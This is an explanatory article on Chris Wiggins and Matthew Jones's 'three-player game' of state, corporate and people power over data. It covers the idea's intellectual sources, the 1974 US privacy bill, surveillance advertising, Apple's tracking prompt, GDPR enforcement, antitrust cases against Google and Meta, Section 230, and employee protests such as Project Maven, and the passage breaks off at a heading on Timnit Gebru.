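# Chris Wiggins's three-player game: state, corporate and people power over data

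## The three powers and where the idea came from

The three-player game describes who holds power over data and over the automated decisions that organisations base on it. The players are states, companies and people. In *How Data Happened* (2023), Chris Wiggins and Matthew L. Jones argue that new uses of data have repeatedly shifted power among the three, and that the outcome is still undecided.

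Wiggins is an associate professor of applied mathematics at Columbia University. When the book appeared, he was also chief data scientist of The New York Times, a post he had held since January 2014. In April 2026 he became head of machine learning and AI science at the broadcaster CNN, according to Columbia College's *Chris Wiggins CC’93 Lends His Expertise as AI Adviser*, which announced that June that he had also been appointed Adviser to the Dean for AI Strategy. His team at CNN works on using AI to raise advertising and subscription revenue, among other tasks, according to Columbia Engineering's *Wiggins Takes on New Leadership and Research Roles in AI* (2026), so he works within corporate power, one of the three powers he writes about. Jones, a historian of science, taught at Columbia for twenty-three years and now holds a chair in history at Princeton, according to Princeton University's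 *Matthew L. Jones*.

The book grew out of an undergraduate course, "Data: Past, Present, and Future", which the two began teaching together in 2017. It was one of eleven new courses that paired Columbia's data scientists with specialists from other fields, according to Columbia Magazine's *Collaboratory Courses Demystify Big Data for Non-Specialists* (2017). The course proposal, Columbia University's *Data*, set no prerequisites and invited both engineers and liberal-arts students, on the grounds that both live in a civilisation saturated with data and should be able to take part in it critically. Students run the statistical methods themselves in Python and read about the political disputes the methods came from. Wiggins still teaches the course, now with M. Whitman, according to Columbia University's current listing.

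The book follows the same path. Wiggins explained its order in *A History of Data* (2023), an interview with Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press. The first part runs from nineteenth-century statistics to the 1930s and beyond, and in it people gain power from data by using it to argue about what is true. In the second, wartime codebreaking has produced machines that can process data in bulk, and holding and processing data is itself a form of power. The third part covers ethics, advertising and the future, and its last chapter sets out the three powers in full.

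### Data, politics and the three powers

Wiggins and Jones use two ordinary words in unusual senses. In their book, "data" means the whole range of data-driven systems that make or shape decisions. For a bank, that includes the model that scores applicants and the rule for acting on the score, as well as the file of past repayments that people would ordinarily call data. "Politics" means the dynamics of power, of which elections are only a part. Calling data political therefore means that a new way of collecting or analysing it changes what some people can do to others, whether or not anybody votes on it. Wiggins and Jones draw most of their cases from the United States.

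State power is what governments at any level can do through law, courts, spending and their own collection of data. Governments can regulate companies and take them to court. In Thomas and Wiggins (2019), *A Conversation about Tech Ethics*, an early published version of the scheme, Wiggins counts even the fear of regulation or lawsuits as a force in its own right. Governments can also make companies possible. After the Second World War the US government paid for much of the development of digital computing at IBM and Bell Labs, and in a podcast interview, Future Hindsight's *People Power and AI* (2023), Wiggins said that governments create the arena in which companies compete. The state's power over people goes back further. Rulers counted their subjects long before companies profiled their customers, and the word "statistics" first referred to running a state.

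Corporate power is what companies can do to people, governments and one another through products, money and the data they hold. Advertising pays for much of this power. A company chooses what its users see and what records it keeps about them, and over time it can change what they consider normal. It can also lobby: business opposition helped cut a 1974 US privacy bill down to a law that bound only the federal government. Companies also restrain one another. Thomas and Wiggins cite Apple, which revoked Google's and Facebook's developer certificates after both broke its privacy policies, and the search engine DuckDuckGo, which competes by promising not to track anyone. They also place the press here, as a kind of company whose reporting reaches people as citizens, voters and consumers and, through them, governments and other firms.

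People power is what individuals and groups can do as employees, users, voters and shapers of norms, a society's shared sense of acceptable behaviour. A technology company needs money, data and talent from the public, and people can withhold any of them. Wiggins calls these refusals the consumer boycott, the data boycott and the talent boycott. People can check governments by voting and by applying the kind of public pressure that led to privacy laws in the 1970s, when Americans worried mainly about files held by the state. Voting also gives them indirect power over companies, because legislatures can regulate them.

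The three powers are better understood as roles people act in than as separate groups, since every official and executive is also a person. An engineer adds to corporate power when she builds a product for her employer, but exercises people power when she refuses to build it or leaks a memo about it.

Legal scholars call part of this "private ordering", meaning rules that private parties set instead of the state. Wiggins told Hendrix that he preferred "people power" because it matches "state power" and "corporate power". On the podcast two months later, he described it only as the less scholarly phrase. The two terms differ in what they include. A lawyer could well classify a platform's terms of service as private ordering because a private party sets them, but in the three-player scheme they belong to corporate power. Voting is one of the main forms of people power, but it isn't private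 ordering because it works through the state. Unlike "private ordering", which groups the public and companies together as private parties, "people power" treats the public as a separate player.

### What "unstable" means

Wiggins makes several claims with this one word. The first is that no player has won, and he told Hendrix that nobody yet knows which powers will dominate. The second is that nobody can foresee the result, and he declined to guess it himself. The broadest is that the contest may never end, with each arrangement lasting only until one of the three powers finds a new move. Wiggins finds this hopeful, because people can still affect a contest that nobody has won.

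Tarnoff (2023), in *How Everything Became Data*, a review of the book for The Nation, reads the last chapter differently, as advice to find an equilibrium among the three powers that would make data compatible with democracy. The two readings are partly compatible, since Wiggins and Jones plainly want a better balance than the present one, and Wiggins does not promise in the interviews that any balance would last. Wiggins's own wording has supported both readings. Spencer (2019), in *Data Ethics*, reported a talk at Berkeley in which Wiggins presented the "3-player unstable game" under the heading of checks and balances, a phrase from constitutional design that suggests a stable system. By 2023 he was saying that the checks Americans expect on their government have no counterpart for corporations.

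The game is a metaphor, as Wiggins himself says. In game theory, a game is a mathematical object that specifies the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of strategies. Theorists then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Wiggins and Jones supply the players and a loose catalogue of moves, but they define no strategies, assign no payoffs and derive no equilibrium, so "unstable" describes their reading of history and is not a proven result. The players are also not single decision-makers. Jones said on the Future Hindsight podcast that companies, citizens and governments are each divided among themselves, and that civil-rights leaders have at times joined with some corporations to check a government and other corporations, without sharing all their values.

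### Janeway's game, with people in place of finance

The idea came from economics. A lecture slide that Wiggins used in 2018 lists a "three-party game" and cites William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, and the 2019 interview again names Janeway as an influence. Janeway's book *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* describes games among the state, the market economy and financial capitalism, but the interview gives Janeway's players as government, people and companies.

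He defines the state as the political body with enough coercive authority to set the rules for the other two, though it is always vulnerable to capture by them. He defines the market economy as the institutions through which people produce and exchange goods, and its virtues are regularity and predictability. Financial capitalism depends on discontinuity, and it earns its return by exposing settled markets to new competition.

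Janeway wanted to explain how societies come to pay for innovations whose value nobody can calculate beforehand. The state funds basic research without expecting a commercial return. The results attract speculators, who invest in a new network such as a railway or the internet, often far too heavily. The bubble bursts and many investors lose money, but the network remains, and the market economy grows by using it. Meanwhile, people ruined by the crash appeal to the state for relief, and the state has to keep the economy going. Janeway calls this configuration "dynamic and unstable", and Wiggins took the idea of instability from him along with the three players.

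Wiggins replaces finance with people, which makes the public a player in the game. In Janeway's introduction, the public mostly experiences the results of what the players do, such as higher living standards or unemployment after a crash, and popular sovereignty is one of several possible sources of the state's authority. Wiggins's version also shifts the problem from how innovation is funded to who can restrain whom. Janeway's warning that the state is open to capture still applies, but his distinction between firms and their financiers is lost, because Wiggins counts both as corporate power even though they often want different things. Wiggins and Jones have to bring investors back separately, in a chapter on advertising and venture capital.

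The scheme was also narrower in 2019 than it later became. Thomas and Wiggins focused on the technology company and asked what could push it towards responsible conduct. They described external pressure from government, people and other companies, and internal pressure from the company's own principles and processes. In the book, the company is one of three powers, and the state and the public are open to the same scrutiny.

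### Rogaway's question

Wiggins took the three players from Janeway's model and drew on cryptography for a way to notice when a new technique has changed their positions. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015), an essay written to accompany a lecture to fellow cryptographers in Auckland, opens with the claim that cryptography rearranges power because "it configures who can do what, from what". Phillip Rogaway, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, wrote the essay after Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013. He thought his field had failed the public by treating its work as a set of politically neutral puzzles.

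Rogaway says a scientist can be political overtly, through activism and public argument, or implicitly, because technical work alters power relations whatever its maker intends. His example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who campaigned against nuclear weapons. Rogaway argues that Rotblat's life's work would still have been political if he had avoided every public role. He also says that politics is about power, "who has how much of it, and what sort", which is very close to the book's definition.

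Wiggins learned of the essay from a colleague, Ben Recht, who told him to read it with "data science" in place of "cryptography". According to Spencer, Wiggins drew from it a distinction between capability and intent. The person who builds a new technique has a purpose in mind, but the next user inherits only the capability. In the course and the book, this becomes a question about each new technique: who can now do what, from what, and to whom? The words "to whom" are an addition to Rogaway's formula, and they draw attention to the people the technique is used on.

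In one of the book's cases, Wiggins and Jones describe the same frontier technology moving from state defense to corporate use, and from data about hostile planes to data about customers. During the Cold War, the United States built SAGE, a computer network that used radar signals to track enemy aircraft in real time. IBM later worked on SABRE, a reservation system that took lessons from SAGE and let an airline manage its passengers from their bookings.

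Rogaway's essay pleads with cryptographers to build better defences against mass surveillance, so he starts from a position on which way power should move. Wiggins and Jones leave that part out and use his formula as a question about history, which they can ask of any technique, including one that did some good.

### Lessig's four forces

Wiggins often pairs the three powers with a scheme from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who holds that law, social norms, markets and architecture all regulate behaviour. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, takes the example of keeping pornography from children. The law forbids selling it to minors, norms lead people to shun those who do, and the market puts a price on it. Architecture is the built setting in which people act. On the internet, that means code, the software and hardware that determine what a user can do. In a passage from his book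 *Code* that *What things regulate?* reproduces, Lessig adds that the four are distinct but interdependent, and that any one can support or oppose the others.

Lessig classifies constraints by kind, while Wiggins classifies them by who imposes them. When Apple revoked its rivals' certificates, for example, a company imposed an architectural constraint. A privacy statute is a legal constraint imposed by a state, though it may require a company to change its architecture. The two schemes differ most clearly in how they treat the individual. Lessig draws the regulated person as a "pathetic dot" with four forces pressing on it. Wiggins counts people as one of the forces, largely because of norms, which people create together by how they behave and which no one can decree.

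On the podcast, Wiggins used the example of paying for news. When The New York Times put up its paywall in 2011, many clever people thought the idea ridiculous because readers expected online information to be free. The paywall was a company's market decision, but it could succeed only if readers abandoned that norm, and enough of them were willing to subscribe. Wiggins added that a public that insists on free information has in effect consented to advertising.

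Lessig's categories also help explain why the game does not settle, since the four forces change at different speeds. Wiggins told Future Hindsight that technology changes quickly and markets almost as quickly, while norms take longer and laws longest. He added that norms can also shift surprisingly fast, often because a sudden change in technology forces people to decide what they think of it. He expected it to take a long time to dismantle the hold that a handful of advertising-funded companies have on the economy.

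## Corporate power: personal data, advertising and venture capital

### The 1974 bill that covered companies

American companies kept files on millions of customers long before the internet. By the 1970s they were recording credit card purchases, flights and car rentals, and lenders were using statistical models of such records to decide who got a loan. In 1974 Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina, who had chaired the Watergate committee, introduced a bill to give people rights over these files. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), the bill covered every government body and private organisation that kept a personal information system. It would also have created a federal board that could investigate violations and order organisations to stop them.

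The bill drew on principles that an advisory committee to the US health department had published a year earlier. Under these principles, no organisation could keep a secret system of personal records, and people could find out what an organisation held about them and correct it. An organisation that had collected information for one purpose needed consent to use it for another. If Congress had applied this consent rule to companies, it would have covered much of what online advertisers now do.

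At hearings in June 1974, the American Civil Liberties Union argued that private files could harm people as badly as federal ones. It said that the five largest credit-reporting firms had files on 54 million people, and that one bureau in Connecticut supplied life insurers with medical information on 13 million. Business representatives replied that Congress had not properly investigated private files, that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already covered some of them, and that customers would pay for compliance. By September the committee had removed companies from the bill, along with state and local governments, and left them for a new commission to study.

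Congress passed the Privacy Act in the last week of its session. The Act requires federal agencies to publish descriptions of the personal data they collect and generally to get a person's consent before sharing it, even with another agency, as History News Network explains. It placed no such duties on companies.

Tarnoff, following the book, attributes the change to pressure from business. The committee's own account is more mixed. Alan Westin, who had directed a study of data banks for the National Academy of Sciences, wanted rules for government files but opposed full coverage because he thought regulating many thousands of files of every kind was impractical and dangerous. The committee also said it lacked the time and evidence to write rules for private industry. Ervin had announced the hearings with a speech about citizens' complaints against their government, so the private-industry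 part of the bill was probably easier to give up.

Wiggins and Jones treat the free use of personal data as the result of a choice that people later forgot. After 1974, they write in a passage Tarnoff quotes, it "came to seem a natural state of affairs". Congress had only postponed a decision on rules for companies, but companies built businesses that relied on having no such rules, and later laws restricted only particular kinds of data, such as the patient records covered by a 1996 health insurance law. Westin had warned the committee that if Congress waited, organisations would build data systems so large and useful that the public would have to choose between disrupting services and going without rights.

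Jones gave a smaller example on Future Hindsight. At some point, web browser designers made tracking the default, so people who objected had to opt out. The decision looked trivial and technical, and most users have never known anything else. Ervin's bill had sponsors in both parties and a detailed enforcement scheme, which is good evidence that things could have gone differently. That isn't evidence that such a law would have survived decades of lobbying, and Tarnoff thinks the authors underrate the structural forces that shape such choices.

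### How surveillance advertising works

Jones said on the same podcast that in the early days of the internet, nobody knew how people would pay for online content or email. Advertising was a familiar answer, because broadcasters had long given programmes away and sold the audience to advertisers. Wiggins and Jones trace the phrase "you are the product" to a video from the 1970s. Surveillance advertising added records of individual behaviour, which companies use to target advertisements at particular people.

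A company that runs a free video app records what each user watches, for how long, and what they skip. It uses those records to train a model that predicts which videos will hold each user's attention, and the app shows the videos that score highest. A user who stays longer sees more advertisements and leaves more records, which improve later predictions.

The company then sells advertisers access to groups of users. One common product is the "lookalike audience", for which an advertiser supplies a list of its existing customers and the platform finds other users whose records resemble theirs. The advertiser pays the platform to find these users and show them a message, and need not see their records.

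A company that sells advertising has to persuade advertisers that it is worth the price. Wiggins told Future Hindsight that these sellers rely on the story that more detailed data about people makes each advertisement more valuable. That story gives a company a reason to keep collecting data even when it doesn't know whether one more detail will improve a sale, and a rival that collects less has a weaker pitch.

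The technology writer Tim Hwang argues, as summarised in Data & Society's *AdTech and the Attention Economy*, that online advertisements mostly do not work and that the industry's figures are unreliable. If he is right, much of the money behind corporate power depends on advertisers' belief that the ads work. Users would be affected in much the same way, because a company that sells useless targeting has still recorded their behaviour and arranged what they see to keep them watching.

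### From a business measure to a rule for what people see

Writers call this competition for people's time the attention economy. Information has become cheap and plentiful, so attention is scarce, and companies need a way to measure how much of it they have won. They usually choose a key performance indicator, a number such as clicks or minutes watched that tracks a business goal.

Once engineers build a ranking system around that number, it also determines what people see. Suppose a news feed has room for one of two posts, and the model predicts a 6 percent chance of a click for a misleading headline and 3 percent for an accurate one. A feed that ranks by predicted clicks will show the misleading headline, even if nobody at the company prefers misleading headlines. Accuracy isn't part of the score, so it affects the ranking only if it affects clicks. If the company switches to minutes watched,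 a different post may rank first, but accuracy still counts only indirectly. Choosing the measure in effect sets editorial policy, although the people who chose it may have thought of it as a sales target.

Wiggins and Jones connect this way of working to contests such as the Netflix Prize. Netflix released a large set of film ratings and offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its predictions by 10 percent. With a single score to beat, researchers who had never met could compare their work, and their predictions improved quickly. They had much less reason to care whether anyone could understand how the winning system made its predictions. "Growth" teams at social platforms also worked towards numerical targets, and they assumed that connecting more people was good.

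Some people doing this work disliked its purpose. Jones told Hendrix that the data scientist Jeff Hammerbacher borrowed from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* to lament that his generation was using remarkable new techniques to get people to click on ads.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci calls the combination of algorithm and interface a persuasion architecture, a system built to influence its users. Deliberate mass persuasion is older than computing, and Wiggins and Jones begin their chapter on it with Edward Bernays, the public relations pioneer whose "torches of freedom" campaign sold cigarettes to women as a sign of emancipation. Bernays needed a staged event and a willing press, but today almost anyone with a budget can use a platform's tools to choose an audience and test messages on it. The tools work the same way for a shampoo company and a political campaign, so Wiggins treats advertising,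 news and political persuasion as parts of one problem.

Wiggins and Jones are more careful about how well political targeting works. They write that there is "no consensus on the ultimate effects" of attempts at manipulation such as that of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used data from Facebook profiles in American campaigns. The effects are hard to measure partly because campaigns aim messages at people they already expect to be receptive, who might have voted the same way without the message. A proper test would withhold the message from a random part of the target group. To measure what the targeting itself added, researchers would also have to compare the tailored message with a single good message sent to everyone. The privacy harm of surveillance advertising happens when a company collects the data, so the case against it doesn't depend on whether the message changes a vote.

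### Venture capital and speed

A free service needs users before it can sell advertising, and venture capitalists, whom Wiggins counts as part of corporate power, cover its losses in the meantime. They buy shares in young companies, expecting most to disappoint and a few to become enormous, so they want growth more than almost anything else. A company without profits can show them growth in its number of users. Charging for the product would slow that growth, so venture capital suits companies that plan to make their money from advertising.

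Wiggins and Jones are most concerned with the speed that venture capital allows. Societies had decades to develop norms and laws for the car, but a well-funded software company can reach millions of people in a few years, before legislators or the public have decided what they think of it. Their examples include Uber, which put cars on the road in many cities while officials were still arguing about whether taxi rules applied to it. By the time a government acts against such a company, customers and workers have come to depend on it and some will take its side, so people power can work in the company's favour.

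Their other example, the office-rental firm WeWork, also grew very fast on investors' money, but it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Venture capital can help a company grow large before the law catches up with it, but the company still needs a business that works. The largest platforms found one in surveillance advertising, in a country where few laws restricted what they could do with personal data. Jones told Hendrix that ChatGPT, a newer product, similarly depended on lax privacy rules, investors willing to meet enormous costs, and a great deal of underpaid labour.

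### Subscriptions as an alternative

"Ads based on mass surveillance are not necessary elements of our society," Wiggins and Jones write. This leaves room for ads that require no data about the reader, such as one for running shoes beside an article about marathons. Their main alternative is for users to pay. On the podcast Wiggins also mentioned donations and state funding as ways to support news, and Jones pointed to Substack, where readers subscribe to individual writers.

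Their best evidence is the New York Times paywall of 2011. When Wiggins cited it, he was praising his own employer's business model, although he had joined the paper almost three years after the paywall went up. The paywall shows that enough readers will pay to support a large newsroom, but because the Times also sells advertising, it does not show that a large publisher can manage without advertisers.

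Subscriptions wouldn't stop companies from optimising measures either. Netflix relied on subscriptions when it offered its prize. A subscription company has good reason to record what its customers watch and to keep them from cancelling, and it may try to increase minutes watched for that purpose. But it no longer needs to sell its users' attention to somebody else, which removes one strong motive for building detailed profiles. However, people who can't afford several subscriptions would lose services that advertising now pays for, and the podcast's host, Mila Atmos, complained about how many she already had.

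### Apple's tracking prompt

Wiggins doesn't want the public to depend on companies to restrain one another. He said on the podcast that anyone who thinks corporations hold all the power can only hope they fight one another in a way that happens to benefit everyone else. Apple's tracking prompt is an example of such a fight.

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission, in a pop-up that Apple designed, before following users across other companies' apps and websites. Without permission, an app can't read the identifier that lets advertisers recognise the same device in different places. Apple in effect reversed the default that Jones complained about in the browser, and did so across the iPhone without waiting for a legislature.

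Meta told investors in February 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Meta had campaigned against the prompt and had reason to stress the damage, but The Next Web's *Apple bows to Germany and rewrites its tracking-consent rules* also puts the losses of ad-funded apps in the billions. Advertisers paid for targeting and paid less when it got worse, which bears on Hwang's argument but doesn't settle whether the advertisements had been changing what people bought.

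France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over its tracking prompt. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* accepted the prompt's aim but found that Apple's implementation was neither necessary nor proportionate. Permission given through Apple's pop-up did not count as valid consent under French privacy law, so publishers had to show their own second request. Users therefore had to agree to tracking twice, although a single refusal was enough to block it. In its own apps, Apple at first asked for no consent, and later asked only once.

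The Autorité de la concurrence found that the damage was greatest for small publishers, because they relied on data from other companies' apps and sites. Meta and Google could still use their large stores of data about their own users. So although the measure cost Meta billions, it may have strengthened Meta's position against smaller competitors.

In December 2025 the Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple a further €98.6 million over the double request. It found that Apple could have given users the same protection with a single step. The authority concluded that the policy had favoured Apple's own advertising services, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*.

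In August 2026 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, closed its case against Apple in return for binding commitments. Its preliminary view had been that Apple was favouring itself. Apple must make the consent pop-ups for other companies' apps neutral in wording and design, and a trustee will monitor it for seven years, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. The changes will apply in almost all EU countries. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that Apple will remove the warning hand and the word "tracking", and that publishers will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why personalised advertising pays for their apps. Apple has four months from the formal decision, dated 13 August, so the deadline is mid-December 2026 at the earliest. Apple told Reuters that the existing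 prompt was clear and that German data protection authorities agreed.

The prompt served people by giving iPhone users an easy way to refuse tracking that most of them had never knowingly accepted, and none of these authorities objected to that. But Apple decided what counted as tracking, and its definition put most of the burden on its rivals. Users had no say in the terms, and the complaints that led to the French and German cases came from advertising and media associations. One of these associations, ZAW, says in *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026) that Apple's commitments still fall short. The French privacy regulator thought a small redesign could remove the double request without weakening users' protection. The German changes go further by also removing wording that discouraged people from agreeing, so more users will probably agree to tracking.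 Publishers will gain from that, but users will gain only if the old wording had put them off a choice they would otherwise have made.

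## State power and people power as checks on companies

Apple's tracking prompt restrained advertisers only because Apple chose to restrain them. In a lecture covered by Northeastern Global News' *What's the history of artificial intelligence?*, Wiggins said that those who already have power are the first to gain the capabilities that data provides. He said that these are now private companies, and that "unchecked power is a concern". In the three-player scheme, that leaves states and the public to check companies.

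### What GDPR requires of a company

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company may use personal data (information about an identifiable person) only if it has one of six lawful bases. For example, the person may have consented, or the company may need the data to fulfil a contract, as a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. The vaguest basis is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data for its own purposes unless the person's rights outweigh them. The company must also say why it is collecting the data and generally keep to that purpose, much as the principles behind the 1974 US bill would have required.

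People can ask a company for a copy of their data, have it corrected and often have it deleted. They can also contest some fully automated decisions. For the most serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Meta's advertising shows how the lawful-basis rule works in practice. On the day GDPR took effect, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems complained that Facebook was forcing users to accept personalised ads. Facebook replied that the ads were part of its contract with users. The Irish regulator rejected that argument in January 2023 and fined Meta €390 million. Meta then relied on legitimate interests, but the EU's highest court ruled against it, and in November 2023 the company began asking European users to consent or pay a monthly fee. Meta had kept running personalised ads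 throughout the five and a half years between the complaint and this change.

Wiggins told Hendrix that Europe had led on privacy regulation and that various US states had followed. California passed the first broad state law a month after GDPR took effect, and about twenty states now have one. These laws include many of GDPR's rights, but most let a company collect ordinary personal data until somebody objects, so a person who does nothing has less protection in California than in Germany. Companies also helped write some of these laws. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted Virginia's.

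### GDPR in late 2026

By January 2026 regulators had announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines, about €1.2 billion of it in the previous year, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Ireland, where many US technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed €4.04 billion of the total. Nine of the ten largest fines went to big technology companies. Companies have paid less than the total, because some have won their appeals and others are still appealing. TikTok is appealing the largest fine of 2025, €530 million for sending European users' data to China, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*. Even the record fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1 percent of the company's annual revenue.

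In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. One of them would have narrowed the definition of personal data. A company holding records under code numbers could have treated them as outside GDPR if it had no realistic way to match the codes to people, even if another company could.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected that change when it agreed its position in October 2026. Its position would still let companies use sensitive data to train AI, subject to safeguards, and would drop the consent requirement for some cookies, such as those that measure a site's audience. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the changes as simplification. Schrems's group, noyb,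 sees "massive loopholes for AI" and a "digital expropriation" of Europeans (*AI*, 2026).

The European Parliament still has no position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that wants further simplification, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest party group has paused Parliament's negotiations. For now, the existing GDPR applies in full. The Council voted to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, partly because the EU's data protection authorities opposed changing it. The United States has no comparable federal body whose main job is to defend privacy.

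### Antitrust cases against Google and Meta

GDPR limits what a company may do with data. Wiggins and Jones treat antitrust, the law against monopolies and other restraints on competition, as another field in which states could regain power over companies. US law allows a company to have a monopoly it won with a better product, but not to preserve that monopoly by shutting out rivals.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in two markets, general search and the text ads that appear with search results. For years Google paid tens of billions of dollars a year to be the exclusive default search engine on other companies' devices and browsers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). These deals also protected Google's advantage in data. A search engine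 improves by recording what people search for and which results they click, so a rival that gets few searches has less to learn from.

The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he refused. His final judgment of December 2025 will run for six years, according to *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (Badini, 2025). It bans exclusive deals and limits default contracts to one year, though Google may still pay for default placement. It also requires Google to share some search data with rivals. PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* describes this requirement as aimed at the company's core advantage. The requirement is in tension with privacy law because it helps competition by passing on records of what people searched for, and the public has to trust the accompanying safeguards.

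Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's argument that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square". The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026), and want the court to ban the payments altogether. The appeals court had not set a date for oral argument when the department filed its latest brief in October 2026, six years after it first sued.

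The second Google case concerns the technology that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. Google runs the main tool publishers use to offer space and the main exchange where advertisers bid for it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together. The government asked her to make Google sell the exchange, while Google offered to change how its products work with its rivals' products. At closing arguments that November, Brinkema worried that a sale would take too long, since Google was sure to appeal.

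The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors. Meta won in November 2025. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to show that Meta currently held a monopoly, regardless of whether it had held one earlier, and that the agency had failed to do so because Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube. He ordered no remedy, and the FTC appealed in January 2026. TikTok did not exist when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. When cases move this slowly, a court can end up judging a different market from the one the government complained about.

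### Section 230

Section 230, a provision of a 1996 US law, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. If someone posts a false and damaging claim about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not the platform. A newspaper that printed the same claim in a reader's letter could face a lawsuit. The provision also protects platforms that remove posts in good faith. With this protection, a company can publish the words of billions of people without checking them first, which makes an enormous advertising-funded platform much cheaper to run.

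Wiggins and Jones present this immunity as a source of corporate power that the state created and could take back. Wiggins told Hendrix that the dispute over it was unresolved and unlikely to end soon. The hardest legal question is whether the immunity covers a platform's recommendations as well as posts. Two months after the book appeared, the Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google*, which raised that question, without answering it. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok after its algorithm showed her ten-year-old daughter a video of a choking "challenge" and the girl died attempting it. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. Other appeals courts have continued to treat recommendations as covered.

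Politicians in both parties want to change the law, but for opposite reasons. Many Democrats think platforms leave up too much harmful material, and many Republicans think platforms take down too much. Repealing the law could help the largest companies, because they can afford lawyers and moderators that a small forum can't.

### When the state wants the data too

In all these cases the state restrains, or tries to restrain, companies in the public's interest. That is harder to expect when a government agency wants the same data. Phone apps collect people's location records, which brokers buy and resell. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Some agencies have concluded that they don't need one to buy similar records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that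 it did not read the ruling as covering commercial data, and the National Security Agency has acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic.

An agency that buys data in this way benefits from weak privacy law. If Congress stopped apps from selling location records, police and advertisers would both lose that source of data. The Privacy Act of 1974 does little to limit these purchases, because the broker who builds the file is a private company. In April 2024, over the White House's objections, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a warrant for them, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own agencies.

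Intelligence agencies also collect data directly from companies. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can require US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans. In 2023, as Congress was debating the law's renewal, Jones told Future Hindsight that the law clearly allowed the capture of large amounts of data about Americans. Congress renewed it the next year, after an amendment to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

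Meta's record GDPR fine resulted from this kind of surveillance. According to DLA Piper, the Irish regulator found that Meta could not stop US authorities from accessing Europeans' data once the company had moved it to the United States. In effect, a European regulator fined a company because of the US government's powers. Within two months, the EU and the United States had a new agreement that allowed such transfers to continue.

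The state is therefore an unreliable check on companies wherever its own agencies depend on their data. Judges and legislators can restrain those agencies, and sometimes have, but they have to act against another part of the government as well as the companies.

### Employees and Project Maven

Wiggins and Jones describe people power as "friction". Employees can leak documents, disclose their salaries or form a union, and each makes it harder for a company to go on as before.

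Employees' power was unusually visible at Google in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Journalists revealed the contract in March, and more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would let the contract lapse, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

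After the protest, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main supplier of Maven's software. Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025. By then it had made large layoffs and fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google probably needed its engineers' goodwill less in 2025 than in 2018, when they could easily find work elsewhere.

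Another protest had a more lasting effect. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Google soon stopped forcing employees to take such complaints to private arbitration, and in 2022, after a wider campaign, Congress gave workers across the country the right to take them to court instead. Google can't withdraw that right the way it withdrew its pledge on weapons.

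Some employees who wanted a permanent organisation launched the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, but it represents a small minority of the workforce and can't make Google bargain over most of its members' jobs. A single employee can leak documents without an organisation, and the company can't undo the leak. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave journalists and regulators thousands of internal documents in 2021, including research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram, and dozens of states sued Meta two years later.

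### Timnit Gebru and the ethics teams

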